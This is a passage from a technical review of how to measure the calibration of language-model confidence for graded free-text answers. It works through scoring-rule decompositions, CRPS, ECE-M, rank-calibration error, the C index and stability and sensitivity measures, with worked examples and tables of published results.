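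2. For the same reason, the variance of S is E[(r(C) − S)²] + E[(r(C) − s̄)²].
3. Solving the second equation for E[(r(C) − S)²] and substituting it into the first gives

average loss = E[(C − r(C))²] − E[(r(C) − s̄)²] + variance of S

The first term is *miscalibration*, the squared distance from mean calibration. The second is *discrimination*, how much the average score varies between confidence levels. Greater discrimination lowers the loss. The third is *uncertainty*, the loss from always reporting the average score s̄. Allan Murphy published this decomposition for right-or-wrong outcomes in 1973, and Gneiting and Resin set out the general version, which covers graded outcomes and other losses.

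The *skill score* compares the loss with that of the constant forecast:

skill = 1 − loss / uncertainty = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty

It is 1 for a model that predicts every score exactly, 0 for one that does as well as the constant, and negative for one that does worse.

Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and match its chances of being right. Suppose again that right answers have a similarity of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.3. The average similarity at confidence c is then 0.3 + 0.4c. The table shows what happens when the evaluator scores the confidences against similarity instead of truth, and when the evaluator then also replaces each confidence c with 0.3 + 0.4c.

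| Outcome | Confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | c | 0 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | +0.33 |
| Similarity | c | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.057 | −0.42 |
| Similarity | 0.3 + 0.4c | 0 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.027 | +0.33 |

When similarity is the outcome, a model that is perfectly calibrated to the truth appears to do worse than a constant forecast, because miscalibration is now 0.030 / 0.040 = 75 per cent of the uncertainty. Discrimination is a third of the uncertainty in every row, because the model's confidence separates better answers from worse ones as well as before. Rescaling the confidence removes the miscalibration and restores the skill score.

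Rescaling cannot remove variation in similarity among equally correct answers. Suppose that similarity, instead of being fixed at 0.7 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, varied around those values with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, because of wording or other factors that the confidence does not reflect. Uncertainty would double to 0.08 while discrimination stayed the same, so the best possible skill score would fall from 0.33 to 0.17.

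The decomposition also helps interpret a low ECE. The 100 answers used to explain binning had confidences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with average scores of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.90. Their miscalibration is 0.0051. Gneiting and Resin recommend taking the square root because it is on the same scale as the confidence. Here it is 0.071, close to the ECE of 0.062. Discrimination is only 0.0001, which is less than miscalibration, so the skill score is negative however much the scores vary within each group, and a constant confidence of 0.886 would do better.

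Gneiting and Resin also split miscalibration into the squared signed gap and what would remain if every confidence were shifted equally to close that gap. Here the signed gap is 0.014, so the first part is 0.0002, while the second is 0.0049. Lowering every confidence by 0.014 would therefore barely reduce miscalibration.

As with ECE, noise in the group averages inflates the estimate of miscalibration. It inflates the estimate of discrimination by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in the average loss, which doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped.

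### Why the loss has a floor

Even the best possible forecast has a loss above zero if the outcome is uncertain. For an answer that is right with probability q, a confidence of q has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 when q is 0.9 and 0.25 when q is 0.5. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated perfect forecasts for 300 cases whose true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The median Brier score was 0.167, and 95 per cent of scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190. A score of zero would require every forecast to be 0 or 1 and correct, and Hoessly treats such a score as a sign of a possible mistake.

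When similarity is the outcome, the floor on expected squared error is the variance in similarity that remains given all the information available to the forecaster. This floor is 0.0144 for the answer that is right with probability 0.9 and zero for an answer that always scores 0.6.

Raw losses are therefore hard to compare across datasets, because they can depend much more on the difficulty of the questions than on the quality of the confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.1, a forecast of 0.2 adds 0.01 to the expected loss. If the true chance is 0.2, a perfect forecast has an expected loss 0.07 higher than a perfect forecast has when the true chance is 0.1. In one of Hoessly's medical examples, forecasts that were 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, far better than the perfect forecasts in the simulation with evenly spread probabilities.

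Comparing models on the same questions raises this problem too when their answers differ. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate that a model that picks one of four options at random and always reports 25 per cent confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A model that gets half of the same questions right and always reports 50 per cent scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the random guesser has the lower loss because its failures are easier to predict.

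The choice of similarity score also changes the scale of the loss. In the table above, the loss falls from 0.167 to 0.057 when similarity replaces truth as the target, but only because similarity varies less. The skill score drops from +0.33 to −0.42 over the same change.

Skill scores partly correct for this by dividing by the uncertainty. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting whether language models will succeed at a task, uses a related transformation by Robert Winkler to compare forecasts for models of different accuracy. But the highest skill score a forecaster can reach still depends on the questions. If every answer has the same 60 per cent chance of being right, even a perfect forecaster can only report 0.6 each time and gets a skill score of zero. Hoessly therefore warns that a Brier score close to that of the constant forecast does not prove a model is useless.

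### Scoring a whole distribution

A model that reports a probability for every quality level needs a different rule. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, compares the whole forecast with the score that the answer gets. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the score is at most z. For scores between 0 and 1,

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(z) − 1{S ≤ z})² dz

where 1{S ≤ z} is 1 if the actual score is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the score exceeds z. As Arnold and colleagues explain, the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. It is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution has the lowest expected loss.

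The steady model always scores 0.6, while the all-or-nothing model scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Both distributions have a mean of 0.6, so squared error is the same for both forecasts, but the CRPS differs. If the forecast is the all-or-nothing distribution, F(z) is 0.4 for every z below 1. For an answer that scores 0.6, the squared difference is 0.4² = 0.16 below 0.6 and 0.6² = 0.36 above it, so the CRPS is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The other expected losses are calculated the same way.

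| Model's actual scores | Forecast: always 0.6 | Forecast: 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0.24 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Each model does best with the forecast that matches the distribution of its own scores. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals the absolute error between that value and the actual score. An evaluator who applies the CRPS to a single confidence number therefore rewards a model for reporting its median score.

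Log loss also extends to a list of levels, as the negative log of the probability given to the level that occurs. It doesn't depend on how far the other levels are from the outcome. Suppose an answer scores 1, and two forecasts both gave that score a probability of 0.2. If one put the remaining 0.8 on a score of 0.5 and the other put it on 0, they have the same log loss, but their CRPS values are 0.32 and 0.64 because the first forecast was closer. The CRPS's sensitivity to distance is an advantage if the distances between scores are meaningful. If they aren't, log loss is safer, because squaring all the scores would change the CRPS but not the log loss.

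*OpenEstimate* (2025) applies the CRPS to distributions that language models report for real-world quantities. It divides the model's score by that of a statistical baseline fitted to a small sample, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better. The paper presents this as a measure of calibration, but the CRPS also penalises forecasts that are too vague to be useful, so a ratio above 1 does not show whether poor calibration or vagueness caused it.

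The average CRPS also splits into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, but the first two are difficult to estimate. Grouping answers with identical forecasts fails, as it does for ECE, when every forecast is different. Splitting the Brier score at every threshold avoids this problem but, like a level-by-level check, can miss errors in the distribution as a whole. Arnold and colleagues instead fit the distributions under the assumption that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes.

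### One number or several

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that evaluators should judge probabilities by proper scoring rules, preferably normalised like the skill score, and use calibration measures only to diagnose problems during development. They object to the usual practice of reporting accuracy or AUROC alongside a calibration error, because the two figures don't show which system is better overall when each system is better on one of them.

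The earlier example of six right and four wrong answers illustrates their point. A constant confidence of 0.6 has a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.24. Giving 0.5 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one has a far worse ECE but a better Brier score, 0.214. This second set of confidences separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so recalibration would reduce its Brier score to zero.

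Histogram binning, the recalibration method that Resin re-examined, can improve calibration while making predictions worse overall. For images in 100 classes, it cut miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003, but discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128 (all figures here except the skill scores are multiplied by 100). The damage was obvious from the Brier score, which rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and the skill score dropped from 0.67 to 0.13.

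A proper scoring rule also has a direct meaning for decisions. Suppose a user gains S − k from using an answer with score S, where k varies between users, and accepts the answer if its confidence is at least k. If the confidence is 0.9 and the score turns out to be 0.7, users with k between 0.7 and 0.9 accept the answer and lose 0.1 on average. If k is spread evenly from 0 to 1, these are a fifth of users, so the average loss across all users is 0.02, half the squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Gneiting and Resin use this kind of construction to build squared error out of simple losses, one for each cut-off.

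Different distributions of user costs lead to different proper rules, which can disagree about which model is better. Suppose answers score 0.9 on average, and one model always reports 0.8 while another always reports 0.99. The second model does better on squared error because 0.99 is closer to 0.9, but the first does better on log loss, which penalises near-certainty more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule should be chosen to fit the application.

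Two proper scoring rules can rank forecasters differently even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two such forecasters whose order changes when another proper rule replaces squared error. They also prove that if miscalibration shrinks to zero under squared error, it does so under every proper rule with bounded losses.

The main objection to relying on a scoring rule is that it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Zhang and colleagues' results for sentences written by Llama-3-8B show how this can mislead. The table gives results on their main dataset. LUQ is an existing method that computes confidence from repeated samples, and plain prompting asks the model for a confidence number.

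| Method | Squared error | Rank correlation with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.108 | 0.09 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.57 |
| Training with the log-based reward | 0.057 | 0.57 |

Plain prompting has a lower squared error than LUQ, although its confidences hardly distinguish accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. LUQ ranks sentences as well as the trained model does, so most of its extra loss is probably due to miscalibration, which recalibration could reduce. LUQ is a better choice than plain prompting for a reviewer who only wants to check the least reliable sentences first.

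Ferrer and Ramos recommend reporting how much the loss would fall after recalibration, but only while developers can still change the system. With similarity scores, the final evaluation should also include this figure. The model with the skill score of −0.42 had confidence that matched the truth exactly, and readers could not tell from the loss alone that all of the shortfall was miscalibration against the similarity scale.

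## Metrics proposed for graded answers

Researchers still have not agreed on a definition of calibration for open-ended answers, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* noted in September 2026. Its review of technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, found no calibration results. Researchers have nonetheless designed several measures for free-text answers, each of which avoids some weakness of ECE but is misleading in at least one simple case.

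### A probability for every score level

Huang, Liu and colleagues ask the model for a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. Their grader typically uses six levels, scored 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the model gives each level a probability. The grader's score can also be a distribution, because people may disagree about a long answer.

Their version of ECE, called *ECE-M*, works as follows:

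1. Pick a score level s and treat "this answer scores exactly s" as an event that either happens or doesn't.
2. Calculate the ordinary ECE of the probabilities that the model gave to this event.
3. Do the same for every level, and average the results, weighting each level by how often it occurs.

ECE-M = Σ P(S = s) × ECE_s

Suppose there are only three levels, 0, 0.5 and 1, which occur in 20, 30 and 50 per cent of answers. A model that always assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 is off by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so its ECE-M is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A model that always assigns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an ECE-M of zero. A model can therefore get a perfect ECE-M by making the same forecast for every answer, as it can with ECE.

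ECE-M also ignores how far apart the levels are. Suppose every answer scores 0.6. One model assigns probability 1 to a score of 0.8, and another assigns probability 1 to a score of 0. Both assign probability 0 to the only level that occurs, so both have an ECE-M of 1, the worst possible value. The CRPS, which depends on distance, is 0.2 for the first model and 0.6 for the second.

Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the *correlation of expected values*. For each answer, they calculate the average score implied by the model's distribution, then correlate these averages with the grader's scores. This measures whether the model expects higher scores for better answers, but not whether the expected scores are at the right level. If a model expects 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for three answers that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect although every expectation is 0.6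 too high. If all answers get the same score, as in the earlier example, the correlation is undefined.

The third measure, *selective F1*, simulates a tool that answers only when the model is confident enough. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable score and a confidence cut-off, and the tool keeps an answer if the forecast probability of an acceptable score reaches the cut-off. Selective F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept answers that are acceptable) and recall (the share of acceptable answers that the tool keeps).

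Selective F1 depends heavily on how good the answers are. Suppose a strong model gives 100 answers, 80 of them acceptable, and its confidence carries no information. If the tool keeps every answer, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and selective F1 is 0.89. A weaker model gives only 40 acceptable answers out of 100, but its confidence is informative, and the tool keeps 40 answers, of which 32 are acceptable. Precision, recall and selective F1 are then all 0.8, so the weaker model scores lower even though its confidence is more informative.

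Selective F1 is also a poor measure of calibration, because Huang, Liu and colleagues choose the confidence cut-off that works best on a separate set of questions. Halving all of a model's probabilities would halve the best cut-off too and leave the result unchanged.

### Four datasets, three rankings

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested six ways of producing a distribution:

- **Token probability:** the probability of the whole answer, which is so low for long texts that nearly all the weight falls on a score of 0.
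- **Yes-or-no self-check:** the model judges several times whether its answer is true, and the distribution covers only scores of 0 and 1.
- **Graded self-check:** the model grades its answer several times on the full scale.
- **Average overlap:** the average word overlap between the answer and other samples, treated as a certain forecast of that score.
- **Overlap distribution:** the same overlaps, kept as a distribution instead of averaged.
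- **Task-specific agreement:** a distribution of similarities from a method suited to each task, such as matching claims or named entities.

The datasets were ASQA (factual questions that need long answers), QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists), ELI5 (open-ended explanations) and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries). GPT-4 graded the answers for every dataset except QAMPARI. On ASQA, its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with human judgments, compared with 0.48 for the dataset's own metric. The table gives ECE-M, correlation and selective F1, in that order, averaged over five models from 2023 and 2024. Lower is better for ECE-M, and higher is better for the other two.

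| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.28, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.30, −0.12, 0.00 | 0.77, −0.08, 0.00 |
| Yes-or-no self-check | 0.33, 0.14, 0.58 | 0.25, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.12, 0.47 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.91 |
| Graded self-check | 0.29, 0.16, 0.59 | 0.43, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.27, 0.48 | 0.15, 0.19, 0.92 |
| Average overlap | 0.36, 0.27, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.38, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.63, 0.09, 0.44 |
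| Overlap distribution | 0.29, 0.27, 0.34 | 0.38, 0.39, 0.43 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.21 | 0.57, 0.09, 0.80 |
| Task-specific agreement | 0.18, 0.47, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.39, 0.44 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.46 | 0.65, 0.16, 0.90 |

The three measures agree on the best method for ASQA and for the summaries, but not for the other two datasets. On QAMPARI, the yes-or-no self-check ranks first of six by ECE-M but fifth by the other two measures. On ELI5, the graded self-check ranks first by correlation and selective F1 but fifth by ECE-M.

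Token probability has the second-best ECE-M on ASQA, although it predicts a score of 0 for nearly everything and has almost no correlation with the grades. If scores were spread evenly over six levels, a forecast with all its weight on 0 would be off by 5/6 at that level and by 1/6 at each of the others. Its ECE-M would be 1/6 × 5/6 + 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.28, which matches the value on ASQA. On the news summaries, the same kind of forecast gets 0.77, the value to expect if about 87 per cent of summaries had the same score. The forecast is equally uninformative in both cases, so most of the difference comes from how the scores are distributed.

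The two overlap methods have identical correlations on every dataset because averaging a distribution doesn't change its mean. The full distribution scores better than the average on both ECE-M and selective F1 on all four datasets, so these metrics reflect information that the correlation leaves out.

Selective F1 also has a weakness on the summaries, where the yes-or-no self-check scores 0.91 despite a correlation of only 0.11. Keeping every summary would give the same score if 83 per cent of them were acceptable.

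The measures also disagree about which model is best. These are the results on ASQA with task-specific agreement:

| Model | Average score | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

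GPT-3.5 wrote the best answers and has the best selective F1, but it has the worst result on both other measures. Huang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that selective F1 mixes performance with calibration and tends to favour capable models.

Selective F1 and correlation can be partly checked against a practical test in which Llama-2-13b answered the questions on which it was confident enough and GPT-4 answered the rest. Task-specific agreement was generally best at choosing the questions, followed by the two self-checks, while average overlap did about as well as random choice. On ASQA, the methods rank in the same order by selective F1, but average overlap ranks above both self-checks by correlation. This is likely because average overlap assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to getting an acceptable score, so changing the confidence cut-off can't separate likely successes from unlikely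 ones. On QAMPARI, however, average overlap ranks above the self-checks by selective F1 as well, so selective F1 isn't a dependable guide either.

### The rank-calibration error

Evaluators often don't have a distribution, or even a confidence between 0 and 1. Huang, Li and colleagues designed the *rank-calibration error*, or RCE, for this situation. It compares the rank of each confidence with the rank of the average score at that confidence. Write r(c) for the average score of answers with confidence c, and C′ for the confidence of another randomly chosen answer. Then

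RCE = E |P(r(C′) ≥ r(C)) − P(C′ ≥ C)|

If an answer is in the top tenth by confidence, the average score at its confidence should also be in the top tenth. To estimate the RCE, the evaluator sorts the answers into bins of equal size by confidence. For each bin, the evaluator finds the share of other bins with at least as high an average confidence and the share with at least as high an average score. The RCE is the average difference between the two shares. Here is an invented example with five bins:

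| Average confidence | Average score | Share of other bins with at least this confidence | Share with at least this score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The RCE is 0.20. Only two pairs of neighbouring bins are in the wrong order. By the theorem on rank calibration, if the RCE were zero, an order-preserving rescaling could calibrate the confidence.

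Huang, Li and colleagues calculated the RCE for GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to the TriviaQA questions. It was 0.038 for the negative log-likelihood and 0.151 for eccentricity, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. They show the errors in an *indication diagram*, which plots the percentile of the average score against the percentile of uncertainty. A perfect measure follows the falling diagonal, because the most uncertain answers should have the lowest average scores. Eccentricity departed from the diagonal among the quarter of answers it rated most uncertain, many of which were good.

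Two answers illustrate what a lower RCE can mean. Asked what NASA had announced finding on Mars, GPT-3.5 replied "Possible signs of life", when the correct answer was flowing water. On another question it correctly named the singer Roberta Flack. Negative log-likelihood, with an RCE of 0.037 in this comparison, put the wrong answer at the 93rd percentile of uncertainty and the right one at the 5th. Semantic entropy, with an RCE of 0.051, put them at the 81st and 86th, so it rated the right answer as more uncertain than the wrong one. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the result, and such a small difference in RCE is unlikely to mean so large a contrast in general.

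Platt scaling leaves the RCE unchanged, so Huang, Li and colleagues recalibrated with histogram binning, which can change the order of the answers. On TriviaQA with ROUGE-L scores, this lowered the RCE of semantic entropy from 0.059 to 0.026.

### What the rank-calibration error misses

Uniform overconfidence doesn't affect the RCE. If every average score in the five-bin table were 0.3 lower, the ranks would be the same and the RCE would still be 0.20, but the signed gap would rise from 0.14 to 0.44. The size of a reversal doesn't affect the RCE either. Scores of 0.501 and 0.500 in the second and third rows would give the same RCE as 0.55 and 0.50.

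The scale of the RCE is also hard to interpret, because a value of one half can mean either that the confidence is uninformative or that it puts all answers in exactly the reverse order, in which case reversing its sign would make it perfect. Suppose confidence varies continuously but the average score is the same at every confidence. The share of answers whose average score is at least as high is then always 1, while the share with at least as high a confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average difference is one half, the value that Huang, Li and colleagues give for an uninformative confidence. If the order is reversed instead, and p is the share with at least as high a confidence, then the share with at least as high an average score is 1 − p, and the difference |1 − 2p| also averages one half.

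In practice, an uninformative confidence will usually get less than one half. Chance makes the average scores of the bins differ slightly, so the bins end up in a random order instead of a tie. With B bins, the expected estimate for a random order is

(B + 1) / (3B)

This is 0.35 for 20 bins and never falls below one third. An RCE of 0.30 is therefore close to the value for a random number, even though it seems well below the theoretical value of one half.

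Repeated confidence values can also make an uninformative confidence measure look good on the RCE. If such a measure takes only a few values, and p_k is the share of answers with the k-th value, its RCE is (1 − Σ p_k²) / 2. A model that reports 0.9 for nine answers in ten and 1.0 for the rest, regardless of quality, has an RCE of (1 − 0.81 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.09. A model that always reports the same value has an RCE of zero, but the binned estimate of its RCE would be about one half, because all the bins have the same confidence while their scores differ by chance. Repeated values matter for verbalized confidence, which often clusters at a few round numbers. Huang, Li and colleagues say that their estimator still needs a thorough statistical analysis.

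A measure with a similar name, *rankECE*, does detect uniform overconfidence and needs no bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the answers by confidence, subtract each confidence from its right-or-wrong label, multiply each difference by the next one in the list, and average the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1})

Neighbouring answers have almost the same confidence but independent random errors, so the errors cancel on average and leave the squared calibration gap. If a model's confidences are all close to 0.9 and 60 per cent of its answers are right, the average product is about 0.3² = 0.09. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, but it can be lower when the gap changes abruptly from one confidence to the next. The proofs cover right-or-wrong labels, but the errors also cancel for graded scores.

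### Later use and a simpler alternative

The RCE is now an established measure in this field. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, lists it alongside ECE and AUROC. The most detailed re-examination is by the statisticians Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025). In *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, they evaluated 180 of the original combinations of model, dataset, uncertainty measure and similarity score using two general measures of ranking.

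The *C index* is the probability that, of two answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one has the higher confidence, with ties in confidence counting half. The *coefficient of monotone association* (CMA) gives more weight to pairs whose scores are further apart in rank. Both metrics equal AUROC when answers are scored only as right or wrong, and are 0.5 when confidence is random. Neither needs bins or a score threshold, and Walz and colleagues provide significance tests for both.

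Negative log-likelihood and eccentricity differ much less on TriviaQA when measured by CMA than by RCE. With ROUGE-L as the score, GPT-3.5's negative log-likelihood has a CMA of 0.783 and eccentricity has 0.749, whereas the original paper found an RCE four times as high for eccentricity. Semantic entropy is slightly better than both, at 0.791.

The results differ more for SQuAD, in which the model answers from a given passage. For Llama-2-7b-chat with ROUGE-L, eccentricity has a CMA of 0.475, and degree, another measure of diversity among samples, has 0.423. Both are worse than random, degree more so. By the RCE, degree is better than eccentricity, at 0.177 against 0.239, and both are better than a random order, which would give one third. The RCE alone therefore does not show that both measures tend to rank answers the wrong way round.

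The two approaches can give different results because the RCE compares average scores, while the C index and CMA compare individual answers. Suppose half the answers have low confidence and always score 0.4. The other half have high confidence and score 1 45 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.45. The average rises with confidence, so the RCE is zero. But if we take one answer from each half, the high-confidence one is worse 55 per cent of the time, and the C index is only 0.46. The RCE is more relevant for predicting average quality, and the C index is more relevant for choosing the better of two answers.

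Walz and colleagues conclude that the RCE is only loosely related to their measures, which they consider easier to use and interpret. The C index and CMA have the advantage of a clear value for random confidence, but they also depend only on order, so they don't detect uniform overconfidence.

### Stability and sensitivity

These measures all compare confidence with a score across a set of answers, but none tests whether the confidence depends on the particular answer the model gave. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show this with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They draw a difficulty d between 0 and 1 for each question and make each answer right with probability 1 − d. They compare four ways of assigning confidence. *Stability* and *sensitivity* are their own measures, and higher is better for both.

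| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − d, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The confidence in the second row depends only on the question, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same value. It is still almost perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on making long answers more factual, gives more weight to AUROC than to ECE and the Brier score because those two can favour a model that just predicts its average accuracy. AUROC reveals the problem with the constant 0.5 in the third row, but not with the second row's confidence, which ignores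 the answer.

A user who gets one answer per question can still use such a confidence to see which questions the model is likely to get wrong, so Xia and colleagues go too far, for this user, in calling it uninformative in practice. It is useless, however, for choosing between several answers to the same question.

To calculate the two measures, Xia and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and have GPT-4o group them by meaning. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidences within the largest group, averaged over questions. For sensitivity, they subtract the average difference in confidence within the largest group from the average difference between answers from the largest and smallest groups, then average the absolute values of the results over questions.

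Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a confidence of 0.9, "It's Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.4. The standard deviation of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.05, so stability is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The Canberra answers differ in confidence from the Sydney answer by 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.45 on average. Within the Canberra group the average difference is 0.05, because the formula also compares each answer with itself. Sensitivity is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

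Neither measure needs a reference answer, which is useful when correctness is hard to judge. They depend on the grouping, but two people who checked 200 of GPT-4o's groupings approved more than 96 per cent.

### Results on real models

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 123 billion parameters. The table shows results for six of the methods, averaged over the models. In each cell, the first value is for SciQ, a set of science questions, and the second is for PopQA, a harder set.

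| Confidence method | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.82 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the end of the answer | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.75, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.21, 0.10 |
| Probability of the word "True" | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.08, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
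| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.10, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.84 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.66 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |

The probe that takes only the question as input is a real counterpart to the simulated confidence of 1 − d. It can't distinguish between answers to the same question, but it is fairly well calibrated and its AUROC on PopQA is close to the simulated one. It ranked first when the researchers combined the rankings from all their measures. Most other methods were also stable but not very sensitive. Larger models did slightly better, though not consistently.

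Sensitivity is low partly because of the scale of the confidences. Platt scaling leaves the AUROCs in the table unchanged, but it lowers sensitivity on SciQ from 0.17 to 0.04 and raises stability from 0.92 to 0.98. Halving every confidence would halve both the sensitivity and the distance between stability and 1, which helps explain why the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.80 in the experiments. A method can look insensitive just because its confidences cover a narrow range, as they should if they predict correctness only weakly.

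Sensitivity also rises when confidence differs between two answers that are equally wrong. Xia and colleagues checked this by measuring sensitivity separately for pairs of groups with the same correctness and pairs in which only one group was right. For the probability of "True", sensitivity was 0.35 when correctness differed and 0.23 when it didn't. For sequence likelihood, the two values were almost the same, 0.20 and 0.18, so its changes in confidence depended little on which answer was right.

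The most damaging case is one of the paper's own examples, in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It answered "Convex", "Concave lens" and "Concave", with a verbalized confidence of 1 for the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0 for both versions of the right one. Stability and sensitivity were both a perfect 1. Neither measure uses correctness, so the model would have received the same scores if it had given 0 to the wrong answer and 1 to both versions of the right one.

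Agreement confidence doesn't fit this framework. Xia and colleagues exclude it because their measures already rely on repeated samples. Every answer in a group would get the same agreement confidence, so stability would be perfect by construction. Sensitivity would be zero whenever two different answers were equally common.

### What each measure needs, detects and misses

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
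|---|---|---|---|
| ECE-M | A probability for each score level; graded scores | Wrong probabilities for individual levels | Distance between levels; a constant forecast that matches the overall frequencies |
| Correlation of expected values | An expected score for each answer; graded scores | Whether expected and actual scores rise together | Uniform overconfidence; errors in the rest of the distribution |
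| Selective F1 | The probability of an acceptable score; a score threshold; a tuned confidence cut-off | How well a tool can pick out acceptable answers | Miscalibration; whether a high value comes from good confidence or good answers |
| Rank-calibration error | Any confidence or uncertainty value; graded scores; bins | Average scores that fall as confidence rises | Uniform overconfidence; the size of a reversal; the difference between useless and reversed confidence |
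| C index and CMA | Any confidence or uncertainty value; graded scores | Whether better answers tend to have higher confidence | Uniform overconfidence |
| Stability | Several answers per question, grouped by meaning | Confidence that changes with wording alone | Whether confidence matches correctness; confidence that ignores the answer |
| Sensitivity | Several answers per question, grouped by meaning | Confidence that stays the same when the meaning changes | Whether the right answer gets the higher confidence; the effect of a narrow confidence range |

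## Scoring meanings or claims instead of whole strings

An evaluator can replace similarity scores for whole answers with labels that are nearly right-or-wrong, so that the ordinary definition of calibration applies again. For short answers, this means sampling the model many times, grouping the samples by meaning, and checking whether the most common meaning is right. For long answers, it means splitting the text into individual claims and checking each one. Another language model usually does the grouping, splitting and checking, so its mistakes affect the calibration results.

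### Grouping answers by meaning

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call their version of the first approach *Sem-ECE*. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question 50 times.
2. Have an LLM judge sort the replies into groups with the same meaning.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the samples as the confidence.
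4. Check the answer against the reference, and calculate ECE over all questions with ten equal-width bins.

"Canberra" and "It's Canberra" now belong to the same group, so neither wording nor length should affect the score. This method uses agreement confidence, which needs no token probabilities.

The third step introduces a bias because the evaluator uses the same samples to choose the answer and to determine its confidence. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and the evaluator draws only three samples.

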